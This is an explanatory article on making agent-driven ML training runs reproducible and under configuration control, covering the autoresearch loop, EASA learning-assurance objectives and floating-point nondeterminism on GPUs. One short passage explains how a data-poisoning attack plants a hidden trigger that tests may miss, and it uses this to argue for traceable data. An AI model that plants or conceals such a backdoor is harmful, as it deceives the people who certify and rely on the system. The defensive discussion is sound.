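# Reproducibility and configuration management of training runs driven by AI development agents

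## Training runs, configuration management and AI development agents

A machine learning training run is reproducible if a second person can repeat it from its recorded ingredients and obtain the same model, or one that behaves the same within a stated tolerance. Configuration management is the engineering discipline of tracking which version of each ingredient went into a product and controlling every change. Reproducibility depends on configuration management, since nobody can repeat a training run without knowing what went into it.

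Rules for safety-critical machine learning call for both reproducibility and configuration management. In aviation, both are part of learning assurance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) term for the planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a machine-learning development. Both are harder to achieve when AI development agents do part of the work. These agents are language-model systems that edit training code, start training runs, read the results and decide what to try next. An agent can make a hundred changes in a night, and would probably not make the same changes if it ran again.

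### What goes into a training run

A neural network computes its output from an input by means of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training run is one execution of fixed code on fixed data and settings that ends in a set of weights. The program usually starts from random weights, takes a small batch of examples, and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on that batch. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. In the simplest version each step is

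wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

where wₜ stands for the weights after step t, gₜ for the gradient of the loss on the current batch (the direction of steepest increase), and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Every step starts from the weights that the previous one left, so a small difference early in the run carries forward into everything after it.

We can write the whole run as w = T(D, C, h, s, E), where w is the trained weights. The data D are the examples, their labels, and their split into a training set and held-out test sets. The code C defines the network's architecture, the loss and the update rule. The hyperparameters h are settings that the training does not learn, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. The seed s initializes a pseudo-random generator and so fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples and other random choices. The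 environment E is the software and hardware that the code runs on, including libraries, drivers, and the type and number of GPUs. Together these make up the pipeline, which produces a file of weights, a log of the loss and usually some checkpoints (saved states from which the run can resume).

On real hardware, a rerun (a second execution of one fixed training run) often produces different weights, even though the notation presents training as a mathematical function that always gives the same weights for the same inputs. The weights differ because GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the order matter. The spread in results between reruns of the same pipeline is called run noise. Fixing the seed does not remove it, because the seed controls only the pseudo-random draws.

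### Configuration management as engineers practise it

NASA, in its Systems Engineering Handbook, divides the discipline into planning, identification, change management, status accounting and verification.

In identification, engineers choose the configuration items, give each one a unique identifier, and decide who may approve changes to it. A configuration item is anything they place under version and change control. NASA's Software Engineering Handbook includes a software project's tools and data along with its source code. A machine-learning team that followed this practice would list its datasets, label files, training scripts, weights files, and container image, which is a frozen copy of the libraries and system software in which the code runs.

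The team freezes a set of items into a baseline at agreed points. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *baseline configuration*, requires a baseline to be formally reviewed and agreed on at a particular time, and allows later changes only through change control. NASA normally controls four baselines over the life of a product. The functional baseline describes the performance the system must reach, and the allocated baseline passes requirements down to its components. The product baseline documents an item for production and operation. The as-deployed baseline records the design once it is ready for flight. For a trained network, the closest equivalent of a product baseline is the exact set of data, code, settings and weights for one model.

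An engineer who wants to alter a baseline proposes the change, justifies it and waits for a decision. At NASA, a Configuration Control Board decides. Its chair has authority over changes to the project, and its members can make commitments for the groups they represent. A change is major if it affects safety, cost or compatibility with other products, and minor if it corrects documents or processes without affecting whether parts are interchangeable. Once approved, the change is made and verified.

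Status accounting is the record-keeping for this process. For software, NASA wants a project to track the status of its data, models, scripts and code, along with the change requests against them. Audits then compare the product with its documents. The archive holds each change request, the decision on it and the reasons for that decision, so rejected proposals are recorded too. This process depends on changes arriving slowly enough for a board to read them.

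### One turn of an agent's search

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, a small public code repository from March of that year, set out a pattern that several later systems adapt. An agent gets a working setup for training a small language model on one GPU and experiments on it unattended. Three files matter:

- `program.md` holds the instructions in plain English. The human writes and revises it.
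- `train.py` holds the network, the optimiser and the training loop. The agent may change anything in it.
- `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and the evaluator, the fixed code and data that score each candidate model. The agent has to leave it alone.

Fortune (2026) reports that the analyst Janakiram MSV nicknamed the pattern of one editable file, one metric and one fixed time limit "the Karpathy Loop".

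The example below shows how the parts of the loop fit together in a single turn. The bookkeeping follows the instructions in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), which adapts the loop to economic forecasting. The edit comes from an overnight run described by a contributor to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

1. The agent reads the instructions, the current `train.py` and the log of earlier attempts.
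2. It makes an edit, say halving the batch size, and commits it to Git, a version-control program that stores each state of the files under its own identifier.
3. It starts the training, which stops after five minutes by the clock, not counting start-up and compilation.
4. The evaluator computes the score. In *autoresearch* this is validation bits per byte: how many bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text held back from training. Lower is better.
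5. The agent adds a row to the log with the commit's identifier, the score, a status (keep, discard or crash) and a one-line description.
6. If the score beats the best so far, the edit stays and the next turn builds on it. If not, the agent restores the previous best version.

In the overnight run, halving the batch size gave the biggest single gain, because smaller batches let more update steps fit into the five minutes.

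The search is the whole sequence of edits and training runs. In Shin's notation, the agent at turn k reads the log Lₖ₋₁ and proposes a script τₖ, the evaluator returns a score sₖ, and τₖ replaces the best script only if sₖ improves on the best score. This rule is greedy because it never accepts a worse script as a step towards a better one. Scores are comparable across turns only if the evaluator stays fixed, so *ASIA* (Piga and Forgione, 2026), another adaptation of the loop, makes it read-only.

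The time limit makes training runs harder to reproduce. Karpathy chose it so that large and small networks would be judged on equal terms, and accepted that results from different computing platforms would not be comparable. A faster GPU completes more steps within the limit, so the same script with the same seed produces a different training run on a different machine, and possibly on the same machine under heavier load.

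Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. Most fail. The O'Reilly contributor's agent tried 40 edits, kept nine, discarded 28 and crashed on three. Shin's agent kept 149 of 661 experiments across three searches. O'Reilly reports that a longer run by Karpathy yielded 20 improvements from 700 experiments over two days.

Automated tuning is much older than these agents, but it usually picks values from a set fixed in advance, such as ten learning rates and four network sizes, whereas an agent edits code. In one of Piga and Forgione's tests, on predicting the flight of a tiny drone, the agent replaced a general-purpose network with one that predicts only changes in velocity and rotation rate and then calculates position and attitude from the equations of motion. A list of hyperparameter values would not record such an edit, so a team that wants to recover it later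 has to keep the script.

### How much training work agents do in late 2026

Companies now use searches of this kind on production systems. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes twelve weeks of these searches in Amazon's book recommendation pipeline. On one system the agent rewrote the entire training script at each iteration, which took 9 to 19 hours. On another it edited hyperparameters and architecture, and got a result in 6 to 52 minutes. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop for large ranking models, the networks that order items in a recommendation system. An early version kept 10 of 64 experiments on one model and 5 of 43 on another. Its successor prepares seven edits in parallel, and the median wait for a result is about three and a half hours. In *Athanor* (2026) a team of agents works from one shared record of requests, checkpoints, measurements and notes, so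 one agent can base an edit on another's result.

Agents also handle more than the training script. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents build the datasets, train and evaluate the models, and keep the experiment log, with ten hours on one GPU for each task. The best agent raised the average benchmark score of four small language models from 7.5 to 26.9, compared with 51.1 for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, and monitoring training runs was among the uses that had grown notably.

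People still steer much of this work. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents find it harder to invent new methods than to improve a given score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two frontier models 3,000 GPU-hours each to devise a new training technique. After an adjustment for slower training, the better result reached 15% of the gain from a technique that human researchers had published. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in their own training also fell short of the published technique. In the *autoresearch* loop, agents only have to improve a score on a fixed metric, which they clearly can do.

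### An illustrative example: the runway detector

Suppose a company is developing a runway detector, a neural network that marks the runway in images from a camera on an approaching aircraft. Its accuracy is the percentage of held-out images on which it marks the runway correctly. One evening the team freezes a baseline and gives the training script to a development agent. By morning the agent has tried 100 edits, each with one training run and one score. The example and its figures are illustrative.

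Run noise in this example has a standard deviation of 0.3 accuracy points. If the team reran the unchanged baseline many times and the scores followed a bell curve, about two thirds would lie within 0.3 points of the average and about 95% within 0.6. A baseline that averages 95.0% might score 94.8% on one rerun and 95.4% on the next. The agent has only one score per edit, so it cannot tell a real gain of 0.3 points from a lucky run.

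The configuration items include the images and labels, the evaluator, the container image, the agent's instructions, the log, the final weights, the original training script and each of its 100 edited versions. The language model behind the agent arguably belongs on the list too. If the company rents it from a supplier, the supplier may update or withdraw it.

### Repeating the training run, the search or the reasoning

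Someone who asks whether the runway detector is reproducible could have the training run in mind, or the search, or the agent's reasoning.

Repeating the training run means rerunning the winning script, without the agent, using the same data, settings, seed and environment. Piga and Forgione point out that once the architecture, hyperparameters, training code and seeds are fixed, the rest is conventional training and standard practices apply. The team can ask for bitwise reproducibility, where the rerun yields exactly the same weights, or statistical reproducibility, where the measured properties of the two models agree within a stated tolerance.

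Repeating the search means restoring the evening's baseline, giving the agent the same instructions and letting it start over. Shin did this with one language model and one starting script, and the three searches ended in three different forecasting methods. Piga and Forgione trace the problem to the randomness in a language model's output. They suggest using a model under the developer's full control, with its weights, prompts, sampling settings and seeds all fixed. That would help, but exact repetition also requires repeatable training, because the agent reads the training scores and acts on them. Suppose the best score so far is 95.30% and edit 12 scores 95.29% on the first night and 95.31% on the second. The agent discards the edit the first time and keeps it the second, and the two searches then build on different scripts.

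Replaying the saved edits is a separate check of whether the log is accurate, in which the agent makes no decisions. Shin preserved each candidate script as a Git commit so that a reader with access to the working directory could recompute the logged scores. For the runway detector, this would require 100 reruns in sequence.

The agent's reasoning is the text that the language model generates between reading the log and writing the edit. Repeating it means giving the model the same context and checking whether it produces the same rationale and the same edit. The model could produce the same edit with a different rationale, in which case the training run would be repeatable but the explanation for its design would not. Piga and Forgione note the related problem that a reader can inspect any single modification but can't easily analyse the chain of decisions that led to the final design. An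 assessor who wants to know why the detector has its architecture will care about that chain, but one who only needs to know whether the delivered weights came from the declared pipeline can ask for a rerun instead.

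## What learning assurance asks to be controlled and reproduced

The main text on learning assurance is EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a human (Level 1) and systems that share a task with one (Level 2). Until formal rules exist, an applicant (the company seeking approval) can use the paper to prepare, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, but it is not a regulation. It sets out numbered objectives, such as DM-07 for data management and LM-07 for learning management. Many come with an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's outline of how an applicant could meet the objective.

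EASA will at first accept machine learning only in less critical functions. For airborne equipment the limit is assurance level C, where a failure would be major, compared with catastrophic at level A. EASA also does not accept online learning, in which a model keeps changing in service. An approved model therefore has fixed weights, and reproducibility concerns how the developer arrived at them.

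### Repeating each data operation

Under DM-07, the applicant verifies the data throughout its preparation. The traceability part, DM-07-4, covers tracing each data set back through every intermediate version to its source data and showing that each operation along the way is reproducible. EASA adds that this matters most where the applicant cleans or transforms data, for example by cropping images, converting units, filling in missing values or removing outliers.

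The runway detector's team might start with 40,000 camera frames, discard the blurred ones, crop the rest and split them into training, validation and test sets. Most of these operations give the same output every time, so an assessor who runs the archived scripts on the original frames can reasonably expect identical files. A random split is also repeatable if the script stores its seed or the resulting list of files. The assessor could check that the files match by comparing their hashes, which are short values calculated from a file's contents that change if the file is edited.

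Hand-drawn labels are harder to reproduce. An annotator who marks the same runway twice will not mark the same pixels, so the team can archive the labels and the instructions but cannot regenerate the labels. EASA addresses annotation through quality requirements and error checks, which do not require anyone to produce the same labels again.

### Describing and recording the training setup

Under LM-02, the applicant writes down the training requirements before training starts. Together with LM-01 and the data objectives, these requirements cover most of the inputs in w = T(D, C, h, s, E).

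| Ingredient | What EASA wants the applicant to specify |
|---|---|
| Data D | Sources, labels, preparation steps and the split into three sets (DM-01 to DM-07) |
| Code C | Network architecture (LM-01); learning algorithm, activation functions and loss (LM-02) |
| Hyperparameters h | Their identification and setting (LM-02) |
| Seed s | A strategy for initialising the weights (LM-02) |
| Environment E | The training hardware and software (LM-02), qualified where needed (LM-03) |

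The seed has the weakest coverage. LM-02 does not mention it, though EASA presents the list as incomplete and an applicant could add it. An initialisation strategy might only say to draw each weight from a normal distribution with a given variance, which leaves the individual draws open. The applicant also sets acceptable levels for bias, variance and stability. EASA supplies no numbers because it expects them to depend on the use case.

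Under LM-03 the applicant documents the credit it seeks from the training environment and qualifies the environment accordingly. In certification, taking credit from a tool means relying on it for something that a person would otherwise have to check. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors that September, EASA (2026) applies this idea to AI-based tools that approved organisations use. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, a team that thoroughly tests its finished weights takes little credit from the library that calculated the gradients, but it takes much more if it cites the library's deterministic mode as proof that a rerun would match. This reasoning also applies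 to development agents, whose edits may not have been checked one by one.

Under LM-05, the applicant documents the result of the training, including the curves of loss and error over time and the performance on the validation data. EASA expects developers to train a model, score it on the validation set, change the hyperparameters or even the type of model, and repeat until the performance is good enough. But LM-05 does not explicitly require records of the attempts they rejected. The runway team could arguably satisfy it by documenting the curves of the run it selected and omitting the other 99 runs.

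### Low variance as evidence of reproducibility

The most direct demand is in LM-07-SL, where SL stands for supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples. The applicant must account for the trade-off between bias and variance when choosing a model family, and provide evidence that the training process is reproducible. In the means of compliance, EASA links the two by asking for a family complex enough to keep bias low, but not so complex that variance becomes high, "in order to ensure reproducibility".

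Bias and variance are terms from statistics. Let f_D(x) be the prediction for input x by a model trained on data set D, let f̄(x) be the average of that prediction over many possible training sets, and let f*(x) be the best possible prediction. For squared error,

E[(y − f_D(x))²] = (f̄(x) − f*(x))² + E[(f_D(x) − f̄(x))²] + σ²

where y is the true label and σ² the noise in the labels. The gap between f̄ and f* is the bias: the family gets the answer wrong on average. The spread of f_D around f̄ is the variance. A developer with a low-variance family could collect a fresh sample of images, train again and expect a similar detector.

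This differs from rerunning a training run, because the data vary. The law of total variance shows how the two relate. If a is the measured accuracy of a trained model, then

Var(a) = Var(E[a | D]) + E[Var(a | D)]

The total variance in scores is the variance due to the choice of training data plus the variance between runs on the same data. Suppose the runway team retrains on many resampled training sets, always with the same seed, and scores every model on the same test images. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and run noise accounts for 0.3, the data account for 0.4, since 0.5² = 0.4² + 0.3². The team could not tell from the total alone how much of the spread would remain across exact reruns.

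EASA suggests estimating variance with held-out data or by resampling. In k-fold sampling, for example, the developer divides the data into k parts and trains k times, leaving out a different part each time. A team could submit these results as evidence under LM-07-SL without ever repeating a training run. Low total variance is still useful evidence, because it also puts an upper bound on run noise. But if every fold uses the same seed, the estimate will not include the effect of changing the seed.

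In LM-08, EASA measures the bias and variance of the selected model as the mean and statistical variance of its error on the development data. If an applicant calculates that variance across the examples for one trained model, the result describes how much the model's error varies between examples, and the calculation does not require a second training run.

Under LM-11, which is more directly relevant to run noise, the applicant analyses the stability of the learning algorithm. EASA's glossary defines a stable algorithm as one whose model does not change much when the training data are perturbed. In the means of compliance, EASA suggests considering random initialisation, optimisation methods and hyperparameter tuning as sources of instability, as well as replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors. It writes that managing these effects supports the demonstration of "learning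 process repeatability". The runway team could respond by training with ten different seeds and reporting the spread. EASA does not list GPU rounding, but the list is open and the effect clearly belongs on it. An agent's search also changes hyperparameters, so an ambitious analysis could cover how much the final detector depends on the path the agent happened to take.

LM-12 uses "stability" differently, to mean that the output of a finished model, with fixed weights, should change by less than ε when its input changes by less than δ. A detector can be stable in this sense even if retraining would produce a noticeably different one.

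### Rebuilding a model from the archive

Reproducibility appears again in CM-01, where EASA lists it as a principle of configuration management alongside identification of configuration items, versioning, baselining, change control, problem reporting, and archiving and retrieval. In this context, it most naturally means that the developer can retrieve an archived baseline years later and rebuild the product from it. Software engineers do this by keeping the source code and the compiler. A machine-learning team would need the data, the scripts and the container image, and probably access to similar GPUs.

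The means of compliance list the collected data, the three data sets behind the frozen model, and all the tools that transformed the data. They do not list the training script or the weights, but the objective applies to all life-cycle data, so it must cover both. In an annex, EASA adds that each configuration item should be traceable to the items it derives from, and that a change should trigger an impact analysis.

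Many networks start from weights someone else trained. EASA calls this transfer learning and asks for special attention to the version of the starting model. For the runway detector, the downloaded weights would become a configuration item, and training would be reproducible from those weights onward. With a model bought off the shelf, the applicant can take credit from the supplier's documentation for several learning objectives, including LM-07-SL and LM-11. If the documentation is insufficient, the applicant has to meet those objectives itself, which may be impossible without the supplier's data.

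The table of changes to a previously approved model shows most clearly how much importance EASA gives to the training environment. If the development environment changes, such as by a move to a newer version of the learning framework, the applicant can reuse most of its earlier evidence on the data, but all the learning objectives from LM-01 to LM-15 apply again, including the evidence of reproducible training. If the same model moves to a new computer on the aircraft, EASA expects no change under those fifteen objectives, and the work is in implementation and verification.

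This is a sensible precaution, since the same script can produce different weights after a library upgrade. If a team showed that the weights were bit-identical after the upgrade, applying the learning objectives would reveal little more, but EASA's table has no exemption for that case.

### No definition and no demand for identical weights

EASA's glossary defines stability and variance but has no entry for reproducibility or repeatability. The objectives use these words for three things: repeating a data operation, rebuilding from an archive, and low sensitivity to the training sample. A developer can achieve one without the others. A detector whose accuracy varies by two points from seed to seed has high variance, but an assessor might still rebuild it exactly if its team archived everything and used deterministic settings. A team that has a very stable model family but has lost its training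 images could train a similar detector on new images, but could not rebuild the approved one.

None of the learning-assurance objectives requires bit-identical weights. EASA accepts tolerances when the developer converts the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer. Under IMP-01, the applicant states in advance how closely the converted model's outputs must match the original's. An applicant could propose the same kind of comparison for two training runs, but the tolerance would have to be wider and would need its own justification.

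The European Commission's expert group on AI wrote a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, which includes a question about whether low reliability or reproducibility could cause critical or damaging consequences. EASA answers yes in its adaptation of the list to aviation, for the type of system that the concept paper covers, and cites LM-07-SL as the objective for reproducible learning.

### Rules and standards since 2024

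EASA is now turning the concept paper into regulation. The terms of reference for this task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as its basis, so binding requirements will likely start from the objectives above. EASA plans to write a general framework first, then generic means of compliance and guidance, then adaptations for individual domains such as airworthiness and air traffic management.

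EASA published the first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data governance, technical documentation and record-keeping. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular aviation domains. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work does not mention one.

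That list does include a new version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released in June for comment until 12 August. The new version extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards), symbolic AI, and advanced automation in which a human may be remote or absent.

Industry is writing its own standard in parallel. A joint committee of the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019, under the numbers ARP6983 (SAE) and ED-324 (EUROCAE). The slides for *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describe Draft 7, which covers only supervised models that do not change in service. For airborne equipment, the draft stops at level C, as EASA does. For air traffic management, it reaches software assurance level 2, which EASA's concept paper excludes for now. A first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. The committee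 planned a second for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but warned that the schedule could change. A later issue is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

### Development logs in AMLAS and records in other sectors

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, uses a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. Developers following AMLAS keep a model development log of their design decisions and the reasons for them, such as why they chose one type of network over another. A separate log does the same for the data. The training curves that EASA wants under LM-05 would let an assessor check how the chosen run went, and the AMLAS log would also help the assessor judge whether the design choices were sound. An agent's log in the style of *autoresearch*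 has a row for every attempt, including the failures, but only a one-line description where an AMLAS log would give the reasons.

Requirements outside aviation also emphasise records. HITRUST, a US organisation that sets information-security requirements, has drafted a requirement that organisations document the link between the training data version, the pipeline configuration and the resulting model. NASA wants projects to document the origin of every data set and to keep evaluation data, metrics and results under version control.

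### Whether the finished model is enough

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), two engineers at the autonomous-flight company Xwing and a Stanford researcher, argue in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that certification needs far less of this record-keeping. Their example is a level C runway detector whose failure probability must be at most 10⁻⁴ per approach.

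To make a training experiment reproducible, they want developers to track much the same inputs as in w = T(D, C, h, s, E), along with the initial and final weights and the training logs. For certification, they argue, developers need only the artefacts that define the finished model (architecture, hyperparameters and weights) and the data set used to certify it. Nobody can trace an individual weight in a large network to a requirement, so they treat the network as a black box and judge it by its performance, much as engineers qualify hardware. A frozen model always gives the same output for the same input, so its artefacts are enough to rebuild it and the certification data are enough to test it. The same training data could also have produced many different models. They consider tracing the rest good practice inside a company but think it might not be as critical to the case for certification.

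Only the finished model goes on the aircraft, and if its hash matches that of the model the assessor tested, a rerun can't identify it any more conclusively. A rerun that produced a slightly different model would create a new one that needed new tests. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their draft as performance-based, though it also includes objectives for the development process.

But the certification data are only useful as evidence if they played no part in the training. Durand and colleagues want the applicant to confirm that no certification example was used to develop the model, and they never split the images from one landing between the training and certification sets. To check this afterwards, an assessor needs a record of the training data. In their alternative, a separate team withholds some images from each collection campaign and never shows them to the developers. This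 can work well, but the assessor then relies on evidence of who had access to which images, which is also a record of the development process.

Feedback creates a similar difficulty. The certification team runs each candidate on the withheld data and returns the results to the engineers, who may then improve the model and resubmit it. After enough rounds, the engineers can fit the model to the certification set without seeing any of its images. EASA warns that iterating after verification may invalidate the test set and force the applicant to create a new one. An assessor who has only the final weights and the test data cannot tell how many submissions it took to reach the score.

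The amount of data also limits what a developer can claim. If a detector handles N independent approaches without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below about 3/N, because (1 − p)ᴺ falls to 0.05 when p is roughly 3/N. Supporting a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ this way takes about 30,000 approaches. Xwing's certification set had 3,488 images from nine flights. Even if each image counted as an independent approach, a perfect score would support only about 8.6 × 10⁻⁴. Durand and colleagues fill the gap with simulated images, choosing the test conditions that will reveal most about failures. In their demonstration, they stopped the search after 33 iterations, at an estimated failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, to show what an applicant might do when a model falls short. The method is reasonable, but it makes the simulator part of the evidence, so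 the developer has to control the simulator's version and validate it against real flights.

Testing is also a poor way to find behaviour that someone has hidden. In a poisoning attack, somebody alters the training data so that the model misbehaves on a rare trigger, such as a pattern painted beside the runway. The model could pass every test that lacks the trigger. If the data set is traceable, investigators can check its sources and changes for signs of tampering. EASA more broadly holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

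The argument therefore holds for identifying the delivered model and measuring its performance, provided the test data are independent and plentiful. It is much weaker for explaining or changing the model. In practice, Xwing's engineers went further than their own minimum. For each training session, they used deterministic settings and took a snapshot of the code, dependencies and hardware configuration so that they could repeat the training.

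### The purposes of a reproducibility requirement

An assessor might want a training run to be reproducible for several reasons, and they call for different evidence.

One reason to make training reproducible is that a model may have to be rebuilt after a change. Suppose the supplier of the aircraft's camera alters the lens, and the team building the runway detector has to add 2,000 new images and retrain. The team would first want to rerun the old pipeline and get a detector about as good as the approved one. If it can't, it won't know whether a later drop in accuracy comes from the new images or from something else that has changed since the original training, such as a library or a GPU.

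Reproducibility also helps in investigating a failure. If the detector misses a runway in low sun, investigators can load the archived weights and repeat the miss on the recorded image without retraining. Finding the cause may require retraining. For example, they might suspect a batch of mislabelled sunset images, correct the labels and train again. If the miss disappears, they still have to rule out that it would have disappeared in a rerun with the original labels.

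A rerun can also expose undeclared changes. Suppose someone replaced 50 training images after the team froze the baseline, without recording the change. If the pipeline is bitwise reproducible, a rerun from the declared images produces weights that differ from the delivered ones, and the assessor knows something is wrong. If accuracy already varies by 0.3 points between reruns, a replacement that shifts it by 0.05 points will go unnoticed.

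Finally, a developer may need to show that a good result was not due to chance. An edited script that scores 95.8% once, against a baseline that averages 95.0%, may have benefited from a lucky seed or rounding. The team can check by training again with other seeds and looking at the spread of scores. A bit-identical rerun would not help, because it would return 95.8% every time.

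## Why the same training code produces different weights

The runway team can rerun its frozen baseline with the same seed on the same computer and still get different weights, because the seed does not control the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

### The randomness that a seed fixes

A pseudo-random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. These numbers can determine the initial weights, the order of the examples, how the script crops or flips images, and which parts of the network it switches off during training (dropout). Python, the numerical libraries and the GPU may each have their own generator, so if a script seeds only one of them, the others can still produce different numbers on each run.

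When a development agent edits a training script, the new version can make different random choices even with the same seed. If the agent adds a layer, for example, initializing that layer's weights uses extra numbers from the random number generator, which shifts every later draw. The edited script may then process the images in a different order from the baseline.

Some variation between runs remains even when a developer fixes every random seed. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations, and found that its outputs could vary between identical calls, by 0.003% in one test. A developer can turn this behaviour off, but doing so reduces speed.

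### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of the numbers in a training run in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, therefore,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

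(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Both calculations follow the rounding rules correctly. They differ because the first loses the 1 before the large numbers cancel.

Many training runs also use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. GPUs usually multiply the 16-bit numbers, add the products in 32 bits and round the total at the end. This reduces the errors, but the total still depends on the order of the additions.

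The number of possible results grows quickly with the number of terms in a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with eight numbers that should cancel to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. A single gradient in a neural network can be a sum of thousands of terms.

### Why parallel hardware is not a full explanation

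Parallelism is a common but incomplete explanation for the effect. According to this explanation, a GPU runs thousands of threads at once, they finish in an unpredictable order, and the order of addition changes with them. But when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times in bfloat16, they got identical bits every time.

The result repeats because the kernel, the small program that runs on the GPU, typically gives each tile of the output to one core, which adds up all the products for that tile in a fixed sequence. The cores may finish in any order, but no two of them add to the same number, so their timing doesn't affect the total.

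Two runs differ only if something changes the order of addition. On one machine, the cause can be an operation that adds numbers in the order they arrive, a library that picks a different kernel, or communication between GPUs. Even kernels that always give the same results on one machine may give different results on another.

### Causes of variation on the same machine

An atomic addition lets many cores add to one number in memory. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is added, but not in any particular order. According to Thinking Machines, the forward pass of a language model, in which it computes its output, usually contains no atomic additions. They are more common in the backward pass, which computes the gradients.

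The main example is attention, the operation through which a language model relates each token (a word or part of a word) to others. In the backward pass, the gradient for one token is a sum of contributions from many other tokens, which the GPU computes on different cores. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same backward pass ten times with a standard attention kernel. The largest deviation in the gradients averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ when every token could attend to every other, and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ when each could attend only to earlier ones. With a fixed order of addition, the deviation was zero. In *FoldAttention*, Achanta (2026) instead rounds the contributions to integers on a common scale before adding them. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so the gradients are the same in every run even though the arrival order still varies.

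Image networks have operations of this kind too. In 2024, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, a team that included researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tested the operations that PyTorch, a widely used training library, documents as nondeterministic (*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*). Only a handful varied in their tests. One was transposed convolution, which a runway detector might use to enlarge its internal maps to the size of the image. The team also got an error when they requested a deterministic version of an operation that was documented as having one. A team would therefore do well to test its own operations as well as read the documentation.

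Automatic kernel selection can change the order of additions even without atomic additions. A library often has several kernels for the same operation, and some libraries time them at the start of a run and keep the fastest. If two kernels take 1.00 and 1.01 milliseconds, a little background activity could reverse their ranking, so two runs would use different kernels, even though each kernel might repeat its own result exactly. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes an industry benchmark for training speed, lists such selection among the causes of variation between runs. In one of its tasks, training a program to play Go, the number of passes needed to reach the target quality varied considerably even with a fixed seed.

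Training on several GPUs involves further sums. Each GPU usually computes a gradient from its share of the batch, and the system adds the gradients together. If it adds them in a fixed order, the same gradients give the same sum. If it adds them as they arrive, or lets some machines update the weights without waiting for the others, network delays affect the result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes a related problem in networks made of many "experts", subnetworks that each process some of the tokens. When several GPUs send data to the same buffer on another GPU, they coordinate to assign positions in it, and those positions can affect the order of later additions.

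### Other machines, library versions and batch sizes

A run that repeats perfectly on one computer may still give different weights on another. A GPU with more cores may need the work divided differently, and the instructions that multiply small blocks of numbers can add the products in a different order on another GPU model. A new library version may include a faster kernel that adds numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines therefore describe their matrix multiplication as repeatable from run to run, but not across GPU models or PyTorch versions.

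The number of GPUs can also change the weights, because it can change the order in which the system adds numbers. With two GPUs, the system might compute a sum as (a + b) + (c + d), with each GPU adding one pair. With four GPUs, each holding one term, it might compute ((a + b) + c) + d. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a way to avoid this by using the same tree of pairwise additions for every setup. Without such a scheme, a team that trains on eight GPUs and reruns on four may get different weights.

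The result for a single example can also depend on the size of the batch it is in. With a large batch, a kernel can keep every core busy by giving each one complete sums to calculate. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts. Each method gives the same result every time it is run, but the two add the numbers in different orders, so the rounding differs. A kernel is batch-invariant if it avoids this by adding the numbers for each example in the same order whatever the batch size.

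A training script fixes the total batch size, but the number of images each GPU processes still depends on how many GPUs are used. If the runway team trains with batches of 64 images on four GPUs, each GPU processes 16. On eight GPUs, each would process only 8 and might use a different kernel, which can change the rounding. An agent that halves the batch size, like the one in the overnight run reported by O'Reilly, can change the rounding in the same way, in addition to making the intended change in training.

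### How a rounding difference grows

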